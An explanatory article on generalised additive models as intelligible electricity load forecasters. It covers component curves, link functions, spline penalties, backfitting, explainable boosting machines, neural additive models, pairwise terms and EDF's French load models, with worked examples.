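# Generalised additive models as intelligible forecasters: what splitting a forecast into components buys in operation

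## What is an additive forecaster, and what are its components?

A generalised additive model (GAM) is a statistical model that predicts a quantity by adding up separate functions, usually one for each input. An additive forecaster is a forecasting model of this form, and each function is called a component. A forecaster for electricity demand might add components for the long-run trend, the time of year, the day of the week and the temperature. Since a component normally depends on a single input, a person can graph it and read it without following the rest of the calculation.

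Hastie and Tibshirani introduced generalised additive models (GAMs) in *Generalized Additive Models* (1986), which they expanded into a book of the same title in 1990. According to *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* (2024), the power industry often uses GAMs to forecast load (electricity demand) a day ahead, either alone or as the main model in a mix.

A model that is free to combine its inputs in any way can fit patterns that a sum of curves cannot, and a component that looks readable may still mislead. Whether the additive form is worth these possible drawbacks depends on how large they are and on whether people do anything useful with the components.

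Hastie and Tibshirani's first reason for using an additive model was that data become sparse when several inputs must match at once. Suppose a forecaster has ten years of daily records, about 3,650 days, and predicts tomorrow's demand by averaging similar past days. If similar days are those in the same tenth of the temperature range, roughly 365 qualify. If they must fall in the same tenth on four inputs, and the inputs vary independently, the expected number is 3,650 divided by 10,000, which is less than one. Smoothing along one input at a time avoids this because each curve then has plenty of data. The sum may still be a biased picture of the true relationship, as Hastie and Tibshirani conceded, but they hoped this bias would be much smaller than the bias from averaging over distant "neighbours". They also noted that the additive form makes each variable's contribution easier to interpret.

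### The equation and the link function

In symbols, the model is

$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here $y$ is the quantity to forecast, $E[y]$ is its expected value given the inputs $x_1$ to $x_d$, and $b_0$ is a constant, the baseline. Each $f_j$ is a component curve whose shape is learned from past data instead of set by a formula chosen beforehand. If every $f_j$ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary linear regression. An input can also be a category. For the day of the week, the component is seven numbers, one for each day. A component that takes two inputs jointly is called a pairwise term, and its graph is a surface.

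The link function $g$ sets the scale on which the components add. The simplest choice is the identity, $g(E[y]) = E[y]$, which leaves the expected value unchanged, so the components add up in the units of the forecast. *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection* (2025), a paper on French-style load models, writes expected electricity demand this way, as a sum of functions of weather and calendar inputs.

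The other choice that matters for forecasting is the logarithm. If $\log E[y]$ is a sum, then $E[y]$ itself is a product:

$$E[y] = e^{b_0} \times e^{f_1(x_1)} \times \dots \times e^{f_d(x_d)}$$

With a log link, a component value of 0.10 multiplies the forecast by $e^{0.10}$, or 1.105, which adds about 10.5%. A value of −0.10 multiplies it by 0.905. This suits retail sales, where a promotion that lifts sales by 30% means 300 extra units in a shop that sells 1,000 and three extra in a shop that sells ten. An identity link would have to add the same number of units in both. The log link also rules out negative forecasts. Simon Wood uses it for count data in his lecture slides, *Generalized Additive Models*, where the logarithm of the expected count is a constant plus three smooth curves.

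Forecasters who take logarithms of the data before fitting get nearly the same thing. Nau, in *Slides on forecasting with inflation seasonal adjustment and Winters model*, points out that a log transformation turns a multiplicative pattern into an additive one, and that the choice between the two hardly matters when the history has little trend and the seasonal swings are small in relative terms. (The two are not quite identical, since the log link models the logarithm of the average and the transformation models the average of the logarithm.)

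For yes-or-no outcomes, an additive model can use the logistic link, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1 but is seldom needed in demand forecasting. Hastie and Tibshirani used it to relate five-year survival to age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes in 306 breast cancer patients.

### One forecast, taken apart

Take a model of demand at 19:00 on a national grid, with an identity link. All the figures here are invented. The forecast for tomorrow, a Wednesday in January, is 63.0 GW, and it comes from this sum:

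| Component | Input for tomorrow | Contribution (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 55.0 |
| Trend | the date | −0.8 |
| Time of year | mid-January | +3.1 |
| Weekday | Wednesday | +1.2 |
| Temperature | 1 °C | +4.5 |
| **Forecast** | | **63.0** |

The component curve for temperature is the whole function, from the coldest evening on record to the hottest, and once the model is fitted the same curve applies to every day. The contribution is the one number that this curve gives for one forecast, such as the +4.5 in the table. Suppose the curve is at +4.5 GW at 1 °C, +3.7 at 3 °C and +2.4 at 6 °C, and crosses zero near 11 °C. Then any evening at 1 °C gets +4.5, whether in November or February, on a Sunday or a Wednesday. If people heat their homes differently at weekends, this model cannot reflect it without a pairwise term for temperature and weekday.

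Someone who receives only "63.0" can accept it or adjust it up or down. The table also shows that tomorrow's forecast is 8.0 GW above the baseline and that the cold accounts for more than half of the difference. If this evening's forecast was 60.9 GW, for another midweek day at 6 °C, the 2.1 GW increase comes entirely from temperature (4.5 minus 2.4). An operator who knows that tomorrow is a one-off public holiday can question the +1.2 for an ordinary Wednesday and leave the weather term unchanged.

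Some of this is possible with a black-box model, meaning one whose calculation people cannot follow directly. A user can rerun a neural network with a different temperature and see how the forecast changes, but the result holds only for that day's combination of the other inputs. With an additive forecaster, the user can read the effect from a graph without rerunning the model, and the same graph applies to every day.

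The table splits the forecast into components, but not its error. If demand turns out to be 60.0 GW, the table does not show which component caused the 3.0 GW miss. Identifying that component takes errors from many days, such as a run of misses that all fall on cold evenings.

### Inputs that are themselves forecasts

The date and weekday in the table are known in advance, but the 1 °C is itself a forecast. *5.6 Forecasting with regression*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, distinguishes *ex ante* forecasts, which use only what was available at the time, from *ex post* forecasts, which use the inputs' actual values. The two are the same for a model with only calendar inputs, such as the book's example of beer production with a trend and a season, but they can differ a lot for a load model with a temperature input.

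The additive form makes the difference simple to work out. Suppose the evening turns out milder, at 3 °C, and demand comes in at 61.5 GW. The *ex ante* forecast of 63.0 GW was 1.5 GW too high. Replacing the temperature contribution of +4.5 with +3.7 gives an *ex post* forecast of 62.2 GW, which is still 0.7 GW too high. So 0.8 GW of the error came from the weather forecast and 0.7 GW from the load model or from chance. Making the same substitution beforehand gives a cold case and a mild case that differ in only one line of the table, which the textbook calls scenario forecasting. It helps to know whether accuracy figures are based on observed or predicted temperatures, because a test with observed weather makes a model look more accurate than it will be when it runs on predicted weather.

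### Why each curve averages zero

The equation does not determine the numbers in the table without a further rule. If we add 2.0 GW to the temperature curve at every temperature and subtract 2.0 GW from the time-of-year curve at every date, every forecast stays the same, so no amount of data could favour one version over the other. Tomorrow's temperature contribution would become +6.5 GW and the time-of-year contribution +1.1 GW, but the total would still be 63.0 GW.

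The usual remedy is centring, which requires each curve's values to sum to zero over all the observations in the training data. Hastie and Tibshirani already standardised their curves this way. *Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2024) mentions the alternative of making each curve zero where its input is zero, which for temperature would make an evening at 0 °C the baseline. But *Just Another Gibbs Additive Modeller* (2016), a paper on software for fitting these models, explains that rules other than centring generally give wider uncertainty bands around the curves, and that having no rule at all makes the bands much wider because every curve then has its own undetermined constant.

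The components are centred, so with an identity link the baseline of 55.0 GW is the average 19:00 demand in the training data, and each contribution is a departure from that average. The +4.5 GW is the extra demand at 1 °C compared with the average temperature effect over the years in the data, not the total electricity used for heating. If the forecaster refits the model to a record with more cold winters, the zero line for temperature moves. With a log link, the contributions are percentage departures from the baseline, which is no longer exactly the average.

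Centring the curves removes the ambiguity caused by constant shifts. But because cold days come mostly in winter, there is still some freedom in how the model divides demand between the temperature curve and the time-of-year curve.

### How it differs from decomposing a past series

Splitting a series into trend and season is much older than the GAM. Statistical offices do it to publish seasonally adjusted figures. In the additive version, each past observation is the sum of a trend-cycle part, a seasonal part and a remainder. OTexts' *6.1 Time series components* defines the seasonally adjusted series as what is left after subtracting the seasonal part.

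A decomposition describes past data, although its output looks like an additive forecaster's. To get a forecast, the analyst must add a rule for continuing each part. OTexts' *6.8 Forecasting with decomposition* gives the usual approach, which is to repeat the last year of the seasonal part, forecast the seasonally adjusted series by some other method, and add the two. The book's example, on new orders for electrical equipment, forecasts the adjusted series by carrying its last value forward. This approach can work well, and some companies use a version of it for all their operational forecasts.

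Time series decomposition is of limited use to a grid operator because it does not connect demand with temperature. If a cold snap raised demand last January, the increase appears as an unexplained bump in the remainder or leaks into the trend. *6.3 Classical decomposition* shows similar leakage in the equipment orders, where the smoothed trend misses the sharpness of the 2009 fall and leaves a run of large negative remainders. The book no longer recommends the classical method because better ones exist. An additive forecaster includes a function of temperature, so it can compute a new contribution from a new temperature. Only the trend is still hard to extend, because tomorrow's date always lies beyond the last date in the data.

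### Intelligible models and explanations after the fact

The word "intelligible" in this literature goes back to *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (Lou, Caruana and Gehrke, 2012), where it means that users can "understand the contribution of individual features in the model". This definition allows the curve for each input to be as irregular as the data require, but excludes complicated interactions between inputs. In one example, the model predicts the compressive strength of 1,030 concrete samples from their age and ingredients. The curve for cement is nearly straight, but the curves for water and age bend sharply, so a linear model would fit worse and its slopes would mislead anyone interpreting them.

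Lou and colleagues ranked linear models as the most intelligible, additive models next and unrestricted models last. They based this ranking on their own judgement, and their experiments measured accuracy, not how well readers understood the models. The definition also sets no limit on the number of curves. One of their datasets has 90 inputs, and few people would look through 90 graphs before trusting a forecast. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later added that people should be able to validate, edit and trust a model as well as understand it.

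A black-box model can also come with a table of contributions, usually produced with SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. SHAP replaces typical input values with the actual ones, one at a time, and measures how much each replacement moves the prediction, averaged over the possible orders of replacement. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so a SHAP table for tomorrow's 63.0 GW could look just like the one above.

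An additive forecaster calculates its forecast by summing its components, so removing the temperature contribution of 4.5 GW lowers the forecast from 63.0 to 58.5 GW. A SHAP table is a post-hoc explanation, computed separately to summarise a model that produced 63.0 GW in some other way, so changing a number in the table does not change the model. If that model contains interactions, SHAP may assign temperature +4.5 GW on one evening at 1 °C and +6.0 GW on another, so there is no single temperature curve to inspect. For a GAM with an identity link, the version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent returns the GAM's own centred contributions, because temperature changes the sum by the same amount whatever order the inputs are added in.

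### Two measures of error

Most comparisons between forecasters use one of two summaries of their errors. Suppose demand on three evenings was 60, 50 and 40 GW and the forecasts were 63, 49 and 42 GW. The errors were then 3, 1 and 2 GW in size.

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, here √((9 + 1 + 4) / 3) ≈ 2.2 GW.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value and averages the results: (5% + 2% + 5%) / 3 = 4%.

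RMSE gives large misses extra weight, which suits a grid where one bad evening can cost more than many slightly wrong ones. But RMSE is in gigawatts, and *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy* notes that errors on the scale of the data cannot be used to compare series in different units. Their dependence on scale also makes an RMSE for France hard to compare with one for Ireland. MAPE has no units, which is why load forecasters like it, but it fails when actual values get close to zero. It is reasonably safe for national electricity demand, which never comes near zero, but not for slow-selling items in a shop. If the forecast is three units and the shop sells one, the error is 200%, and if it sells none, the percentage is undefined. Partly for this reason, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposes the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's errors by those of a naive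 forecast on the same series.

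## How are the component curves learned from data?

Someone building a forecaster like the 19:00 grid model chooses the inputs, and software then finds a curve for each one. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) separates the choice of what kind of function each curve may be from the choice of how to optimise the curves. The usual functions are splines, small decision trees and small neural networks. The choice of function affects both what the curves look like and how closely they fit the data.

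### Splines with a smoothing penalty

A spline is a smooth curve made by joining polynomial pieces. To fit one, the software starts from basis functions, which are fixed curves, often shaped like overlapping bumps along the input's range. For temperature, one bump might peak at 0 °C, the next at 3 °C, and so on. The component curve is a weighted sum of these:

$$f(x) = \beta_1 b_1(x) + \beta_2 b_2(x) + \dots + \beta_K b_K(x)$$

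Only the weights $\beta$ are unknown, so fitting the whole additive model becomes a linear regression with many columns. In *GAM for large datasets and load forecasting*, Wood and Goude suggest roughly 10 to 100 weights per curve.

With that many weights, ordinary least squares would bend the curves to follow noise. The software therefore minimises the squared error plus a smoothing penalty:

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j J(f_j)$$

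Here $J(f_j)$ measures how wiggly curve $j$ is, and $\lambda_j$ sets how much that wiggliness counts. A common choice for $J$ is the integral of the squared second derivative, which is zero for any straight line. A simpler version sums the squares of $\beta_{k-1} - 2\beta_k + \beta_{k+1}$ over neighbouring weights.

Suppose the data show extra demand of 4 GW at 0 °C, 5 GW at 5 °C and 2 GW at 10 °C, and the curve has one weight for each temperature. With no penalty, the curve passes through all three points, so demand rises as the evening warms from 0 to 5 °C, which is probably noise. The penalty term for this curve is $(4 - 10 + 2)^2 = 16$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise between fit and smoothness is 4.57, 3.86 and 2.57 GW, and the rise disappears. With a very large $\lambda$, the values become 4.67, 3.67 and 2.67 GW, which lie on a straight line that still slopes downwards. A strong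 linear effect of temperature therefore survives any amount of smoothing.

### Choosing how much to smooth

The obvious way to set $\lambda$ is cross-validation: leave out an observation, fit the model to the rest, see how well it predicts the missing one, and repeat. Refitting for every observation would be slow, so Wood and Goude describe generalised cross-validation, which needs one fit for each trial value of $\lambda$. It picks the $\lambda$ that minimises

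$$V(\lambda) = \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{(n - \text{edf})^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and edf, the effective degrees of freedom, is the number of unrestricted weights to which the penalised curves are equivalent. In the three-temperature example, the edf is 3 with no penalty, 2.14 at $\lambda = 1$ and 2 for the straight line.

The score is the squared error divided by (n − d)², where n is the number of observations and d is the effective degrees of freedom. A wigglier curve always lowers the squared error, but it also lowers the divisor. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a smooth fit to 1,000 evenings has 10 effective degrees of freedom and a squared error of 4,000, while a wigglier fit has 40 and 3,900. The scores are 0.00408 and 0.00423, and the lower score is preferred, so the smooth fit is chosen even though it follows the data less closely.

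Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is another way to choose $\lambda$. Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, explains it by treating the penalty as a prior belief that smooth curves are more probable than wiggly ones. Each value of $\lambda$ then corresponds to a population of plausible curves, and REML scores the value by how well curves drawn at random from that population fit the data on average. If $\lambda$ is too small, most of those curves wiggle far away from the data, and if it is too large, they are too stiff to get near it. According to *Estimating Semiparametric and Nonparametric Fixed Effects Panel Data Models with mgcv* (2026), REML is the default in the large-data function of mgcv, Wood's widely used R package. The package solves for the weights at a trial $\lambda$, computes the score, and searches for a better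 $\lambda$.

The number of basis functions therefore matters less than one might expect, provided it is large enough. Wood smoothed a record of global annual temperatures since 1850 with 50 basis functions, and REML reduced the curve to 11.7 effective degrees of freedom.

The same reasoning gives a confidence band around each curve, because combining a prior with data yields a range of plausible weights. Wood reports that these bands have very good coverage when averaged over the observed range of the input, but this doesn't guarantee good coverage at every point. A 95% band for temperature may contain the true curve about 95% of the time across all evenings and still be too narrow on the coldest ones, when a grid operator most wants to rely on it.

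### Fitting a large load record

A spline model needs a matrix with one row per observation and one column per weight, which can be too large for a computer's memory. Wood and Goude worked with half-hourly French demand from September 2002 to August 2008, about 105,000 rows. Pierrot and Goude had earlier forecast this load with 48 separate models, one for each half-hour of the day. Because the models are separate, the temperature curves for 19:00 and 19:30 need not be similar. Each model also uses only 1/48 of the data, and all 48 need checking after each update.

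Wood, Goude and Shaw (2015), in *Generalized additive models for large data sets*, showed how to avoid storing the matrix. The least-squares solution can be computed from a much smaller summary of the data, whose size depends on the number of weights. The software can build the summary from one block of rows at a time, discarding each block after use. In one of their examples, an air pollution model with 802 weights and 1.2 million observations, the full matrix would hold about 960 million numbers, while the summary holds about 640,000. Fitting took 12.5 minutes on a $600 PC, while older methods took 11.5 minutes on the data for Chicago alone.

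New data can be added to the fit as another block. Wood and Goude fitted a single model for French load in under 30 minutes and could update it in under two. They forecast the following year one day at a time, updating the model as they went, and got a MAPE of 1.62%, against 1.46% on the fitting data. The small gap suggests that the penalty kept most of the noise out of the curves.

Wood and Goude also had to deal with errors that persist. A load model that is 1 GW too low at 19:00 will probably be nearly 1 GW too low at 19:30, and they estimated that 98% of each error carries over to the next half-hour. When they set this figure to zero, the model overfitted and its forecasts got worse. If the fitting method treats every half-hour as independent, a long run of similar errors looks like strong evidence for a bend in some curve.

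### Backfitting

Hastie and Tibshirani's original procedure, backfitting, fits one curve at a time instead of solving for all the weights together:

1. Set the baseline to average demand and every curve to zero.
2. Pick an input. Subtract the baseline and all the other curves from demand, and smooth what is left against this input. The result, after centring, is the input's new curve.
3. Move to the next input. After the last one, start again, and stop when the curves no longer change.

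Four evenings of data are enough to fit the curves by hand. Suppose demand was 60 GW on a cold weekday, 50 on a mild weekday, 52 on a cold weekend day and 42 on a mild weekend day. The baseline is the average, 51. Weekdays average 55 and weekends 47, so the day-type curve is +4 and −4. Subtracting the baseline and the day-type curve leaves +5 on both cold evenings and −5 on both mild ones, which is the temperature curve. The baseline and two curves now fit all four evenings exactly, so a second pass would change nothing.

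This works in one pass because each type of day has one cold and one mild evening. Now drop the mild weekend evening. Weekdays still average 55, but the only weekend evening is the cold one at 52, so the estimated gap between weekday and weekend is 3 GW instead of 8. Part of the weekend's lower demand has been hidden by the cold. Later passes repair the estimate:

| Pass | Weekday minus weekend (GW) | Cold minus mild (GW) | Forecast for a mild weekend evening (GW) |
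|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 7.50 | 47.00 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 9.38 | 43.25 |
| 3 | 7.69 | 9.84 | 42.31 |
| Limit | 8 | 10 | 42 |

In this example, the error in the weekday gap shrinks by a factor of four with each pass. It would shrink more slowly if day type and temperature overlapped more. Stopping early is risky because the unfinished curves depend on which input was fitted first. If the temperature curve is fitted first, both gaps are 6 GW after one pass.

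*FXAM* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) identifies this one-at-a-time updating as a reason backfitting is slow on data with many categorical inputs, and instead updates the values of all the categories together. In the three-evening example, a joint solution gives 8 and 10 at once. Backfitting also does not determine how smooth each curve should be. Wood considers estimating smoothness during fitting necessary to get the full practical benefit of flexible curves, which is a strong reason to prefer penalised regression when all the components are splines.

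### Boosting one input at a time

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) also cycles through the inputs, but takes a tiny step each time. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the first implementation in *InterpretML*, a Microsoft software package. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) gives the full algorithm. The algorithm divides each input into bins, such as narrow ranges of temperature, and starts with a constant forecast and flat curves. For one input at a time, it computes the current errors and fits a very small decision tree that predicts them from that input alone. A tree with one cut might predict errors of +1.5 GW below 4 °C and −0.5 GW above it. The algorithm adds a small fraction of this tree, set by the learning rate, to the input's curve, then moves to the next input. After thousands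 of rounds, the temperature curve is the sum of all the scaled temperature trees.

Because boosting takes small steps, the order of the inputs hardly matters. With a learning rate of 0.1 on the three evenings, the first round gives a weekday gap of 0.30 GW if day type is fitted first and 0.33 GW if temperature is. One pass of backfitting gave 3 GW and 6 GW respectively. As boosting continues, the weekday and temperature gaps grow together towards 8 GW and 10 GW, so neither input is credited with their shared effect just because it was fitted first. If boosting stops early, both gaps are too small.

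After training, the software stores each curve as a lookup table with one number per bin. To make a forecast, it looks up the number for each input and adds these numbers together, so prediction is fast even though training is slow.

InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation lists trees with two leaves, a learning rate of 0.04 and up to 25,000 rounds, with training stopping once a held-out 15% of the data shows no further improvement. Since version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, the default has no longer been purely cyclic. It takes ten "greedy" steps, each on whichever input currently helps most, for every cyclic step. InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs* describes using heavily regularised rounds first to set a smooth basic shape, then greedy steps to fit the remaining sharp transitions. According to the documentation, these changes may alter the curves, so two analysts with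 the same data but different versions of the package could get different graphs. A forecasting team that reads its curves should record the version and settings with them.

The software trains the EBM on several random splits of the data, 16 by default. It averages the resulting curves and uses their spread for the error bars. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, argue that this resampling takes a lot of computation and has only a heuristic justification. They changed the algorithm so that each curve is a running average of trees instead of a running sum. This let them prove that the error in each curve approaches a normal distribution, which gives confidence intervals without retraining.

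Their theory also quantifies the advantage of adding curves. The mean squared error falls in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, so eight times as much data cuts it to a quarter. An earlier boosting method without the additive restriction has a guaranteed rate of only $n^{-1/5}$ with four inputs, so the same increase in data cuts that bound by about a third. These results assume independent observations, but half-hourly load is far from independent, as the 98% carry-over shows. An operator should therefore not assume that such intervals are accurate for a load curve.

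### One small network per input

*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each input its own small neural network and adds up the outputs. Training adjusts all the networks at once to reduce the error of the sum, so there is no need to cycle through them or choose an order. Each network takes a single number, such as the temperature, so its output is an ordinary component curve.

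Ordinary neural networks proved too smooth to learn component curves with sharp jumps. Agarwal and colleagues tested them on 100 evenly spaced input values, each with its own random probability of a "yes" and 100 labels. A network with 1,024 hidden units was large enough to follow the jumps but learned a fairly smooth curve. Replacing the standard units with "exp-centered" (ExU) units, which compute $e^w(x - b)$ before the usual activation function, let the network follow the jumps. Raising $w$ from 3 to 4 increases the slope from about 20 to about 55, so small changes in $w$ during training can produce a sharp jump in the curve.

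The probabilities in that test were random, so it measures only the ability to fit jagged data. On real data the same ability can lead to overfitting, and Agarwal and colleagues needed strong regularisation to control it. They recommend training an ensemble of models and drawing all the curves on one graph, with shading to show the amount of data. Where the curves spread apart, the data are usually sparse.

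### Smooth, stepped and jagged curves

If a cheap night tariff starts at 23:00 and thousands of water heaters switch on, demand jumps within minutes. A penalised spline for time of day will spread the jump over the neighbouring half-hours, because the penalty discourages sudden changes. Agarwal and colleagues criticise splines in general for this, citing Caruana and colleagues' finding that splines miss real detail in medical data. A forecaster who knows about the tariff can add a separate yes-or-no input for it, but a jump the forecaster doesn't know about will stay blurred.

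An EBM can place a step at 23:00, but it also puts steps in the temperature curve, where people's heating presumably responds gradually. If a step falls at 3.0 °C, revising the weather forecast from 3.1 to 2.9 °C moves the load forecast by the whole step, while revising it from 2.9 to 2.7 °C may not move it at all. Averaging over many runs makes the steps smaller but doesn't remove them. A neural additive model's curves can be smooth or jagged, depending on its units. In Agarwal and colleagues' intensive-care data, the two versions produced visibly different curves with almost identical accuracy, so accuracy was no basis for preferring either shape.

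The methods also differ outside the range of the training data. On an evening colder than any in that data, an EBM uses the value of its coldest bin, so the heating effect stops growing. A natural cubic spline continues in a straight line at its final slope. The straight line is usually the better guess for a cold snap, although its slope depends on the few coldest evenings in the data.

### Terms for pairs of inputs

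Sometimes no sum of single-input curves fits the data. If the mild weekend evening in the four-evening example changes from 42 to 46 GW, cold adds 10 GW on weekdays but only 6 GW at weekends. The best additive fit then has a baseline of 52 GW, ±3 GW for day type and ±4 GW for temperature. It is 1 GW too low on the cold weekday and mild weekend evenings, and 1 GW too high on the other two. A pairwise term for day type and temperature removes these errors by adding 1 GW on the first two evenings and subtracting 1 GW on the others. A GAM with such terms is called a GA2M. For two numerical inputs, the software draws the pairwise term as a heat map.

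Choosing which pairs to include is difficult because ten inputs have 45 possible pairs and 100 inputs have 4,950, and fitting a full surface for each would take too long. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed a quick test called FAST. It first fits the single-input curves. Then, for each pair, it cuts each input once, which divides the data into four quadrants, and uses the average remaining error in each quadrant as the prediction there. It tries every combination of cuts and records the largest fall in squared error. In the example above, the quadrants are the four evenings, and the squared error falls from 4 to 0. Running totals let the software evaluate each combination without going back through the data. Boosting then fits full surfaces to the remaining errors for the pairs with the largest falls, while the single-input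 curves stay fixed.

On 10,000 artificial data points with ten inputs and 11 interacting pairs, FAST ranked ten of the 11 above every pair that did not interact. It took about ten seconds, while one of the accurate alternatives took almost a week. With 100 inputs, FAST needed a million or more observations to rank pairs well.

Correlated inputs can make FAST pick a false pair. If the effect of temperature depends on the hour, then hour and time of year may also seem to interact, because cold days come in winter. Lou and colleagues tested a case like this by making an irrelevant input correlate with a relevant one. FAST picked a false pair, but the pair's weight fell quickly as boosting continued and the true pair came to account for the effect. Krúpová and colleagues point to a remaining problem, which is that adding a pairwise term can change the apparent effect of the single inputs in it.

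Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, instead look for interactions using a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance on many artificial tables that can predict from a new table without further tuning. Their method, TabDistill, masks inputs in different combinations to find groups that jointly affect the model's prediction for each row. It then counts how often each group appears across rows and passes the most frequent groups to an EBM as extra terms.

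Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 data sets and ranked nine ways of choosing the terms, seven of them versions of TabDistill. On the regression tasks, the main version had an average rank of 3.52 by mean absolute error, against 4.64 for FAST (lower is better). The advantage was largest with one extra term (1.82 against 3.56) and small with eight (4.23 against 4.91). Ranks don't show how much the error fell, and every data set had fewer than 2,000 rows and ten inputs, so it is hard to tell how much the method would help on a national load record. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a lot of computation on large data sets and can pass on the foundation model's mistakes. Unlike FAST, TabDistill can also return groups of three inputs. In data on used Fiat 500 cars, it found a joint effect of longitude, latitude and model type on price, which takes a separate map for each model type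 to display.

### How many graphs there are to read

The EBM algorithm visits each input in turn, so the model has a curve for every input, including useless ones, as *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out. InterpretML also adds pairwise terms, by default 0.9 times as many as there are inputs. A forecaster with 20 inputs therefore produces 20 curves and 18 heat maps, and one with 100 inputs produces 190 graphs. Lou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 pairs in their experiments.

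Heat maps are also harder to estimate than curves. InterpretML allows up to 64 bins per input in a pairwise term, or 4,096 cells. Ten years of daily records would leave fewer than one day per cell on average, so much of the heat map would be estimated from neighbouring cells. Splines have a similar problem, since an input with ten basis functions needs ten weights on its own and 100 when paired with another input that has ten.

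Lou and colleagues rank the terms by the standard deviation of their contributions over the data to decide which to read first. A temperature curve that typically moves the forecast by 3 GW ranks far above a heat map that moves it by 0.05 GW. Because the ranking reflects typical days, a component that matters only on a few holidays a year will rank near the bottom even if it moves those forecasts by several gigawatts.

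## How are trend, season, holidays and weather turned into separate terms?

Électricité de France (EDF), the main French electricity supplier, uses GAMs as its lead forecasting tool. Its models have more terms than the invented 19:00 model, and several of the extra ones concern temperature. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, set out one for national demand:

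$$\begin{aligned} y = {} & \underbrace{\alpha_{ij} + f_1(t) + f_2(\text{ToY})}_{\text{calendar and trend}} + \underbrace{\beta_i\,\text{Load1D} + \gamma\,\text{Load1W}}_{\text{past load}} \\ & + \underbrace{f_3(\text{Temp}, t) + f_4(\text{Temp95}) + f_5(\text{Temp99}) + f_6(\text{TempMin99}, \text{TempMax99})}_{\text{weather}} + \varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

Here $y$ is demand on date $t$, $i$ is the type of day, $j$ is summer or winter time, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Load1D and Load1W are demand one day and one week earlier. Obst and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each of the 48 half-hours of the day, so the 19:00 model uses only past demand at 19:00, and the formula needs no term for time of day.

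### Calendar and trend

The first term, $\alpha_{ij}$, is a table of 14 constants, one for each of seven day types under each clock setting. The clock setting matters because 19:00 in summer time is 18:00 in winter time, so it is lighter outside than at 19:00 in winter time. Demand at a given clock time can jump when the clocks change, and a smooth curve would blur the jump.

The trend, $f_1(t)$, is a gently bending curve against the date that covers slow changes such as economic and population growth. The time-of-year input, ToY, runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, so $f_2$ is a curve that repeats every year. It covers yearly patterns that the temperature terms do not explain, such as lighting and summer holidays.

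The term $f_3(\text{Temp}, t)$ is a surface that gives a curve of electricity demand against temperature for each date. In France, this curve falls steeply as cold evenings get milder and rises again in hot weather, when people use air conditioning. Because the curve depends on the date, it can become steeper or flatter over the years as people install or replace electric heaters.

### Smoothed temperature

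Buildings cool slowly, so the heating they need this evening depends on the past few days as well as on the temperature now. The inputs Temp95 and Temp99 are running averages that take this into account:

$$\theta_t = a\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-a)\,T_t$$

Here $T_t$ is the current temperature, $\theta_t$ is the smoothed one, and $a$ is 0.95 or 0.99. Suppose the temperature has been 10 °C for weeks and drops to 0 °C. If the averages are updated every half-hour, they follow like this:

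| Time since the drop | Temperature (°C) | Temp95 (°C) | Temp99 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0 | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0.9 | 6.2 |
| 2 days | 0 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 5 days | 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Temp95 adjusts almost fully to a change in temperature within a day, while Temp99 takes most of a week. The model can therefore forecast more demand on the fifth cold evening than on the first, even at the same temperature. The last term, $f_6$, is a surface over the smoothed daily minimum and maximum temperatures.

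An operator who wants the effect of the weather on tomorrow's demand has to add up four contributions, $f_3$ to $f_6$. The separate curves are harder to use because Temp99 changes only after the temperature has changed. The whole forecaster has four curves and two surfaces for each half-hour, or 288 graphs in total.

### From two blocks to thousands of substations

EDF was separating weather from other influences on demand long before it used GAMs. Its nonlinear regression models for demand date from the late 1980s. In *A Non-Linear Regression Model for Mid-Term Load Forecasting and Improvements in Seasonality*, Bruhns, Deurveilher and Roy described the version in use in 2005, which adds a weather-dependent part to a weather-independent part.

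The weather-independent part is the product of a daily load shape for each day type, a yearly season and a trend, so a trend of 2% raises this part by 2% at every hour. The yearly season for each hour is the sum of four pairs of sine and cosine waves, plus constants for about ten special periods around clock changes and holidays. Bruhns and colleagues found that they did not need a separate input for day length with this season.

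The weather-dependent part has a heating term and a cooling term. The heating term is zero in mild weather and grows in a straight line as the temperature falls below a threshold. The corner at the threshold is rounded because people switch on heating at different temperatures. The heating term uses a mixture of the current temperature and a smoothed one, adjusted for cloud cover.

Bruhns and colleagues knew that the straight line was a rough approximation. In extreme cold, demand may rise faster because people plug in extra heaters, or level off because every heater is already running. They considered non-parametric curves "especially effective" for such cases but rejected them as harder to interpret and to use for stress tests. With the straight line, a planner can get a definite estimate for an evening at −15 °C and see how it was reached.

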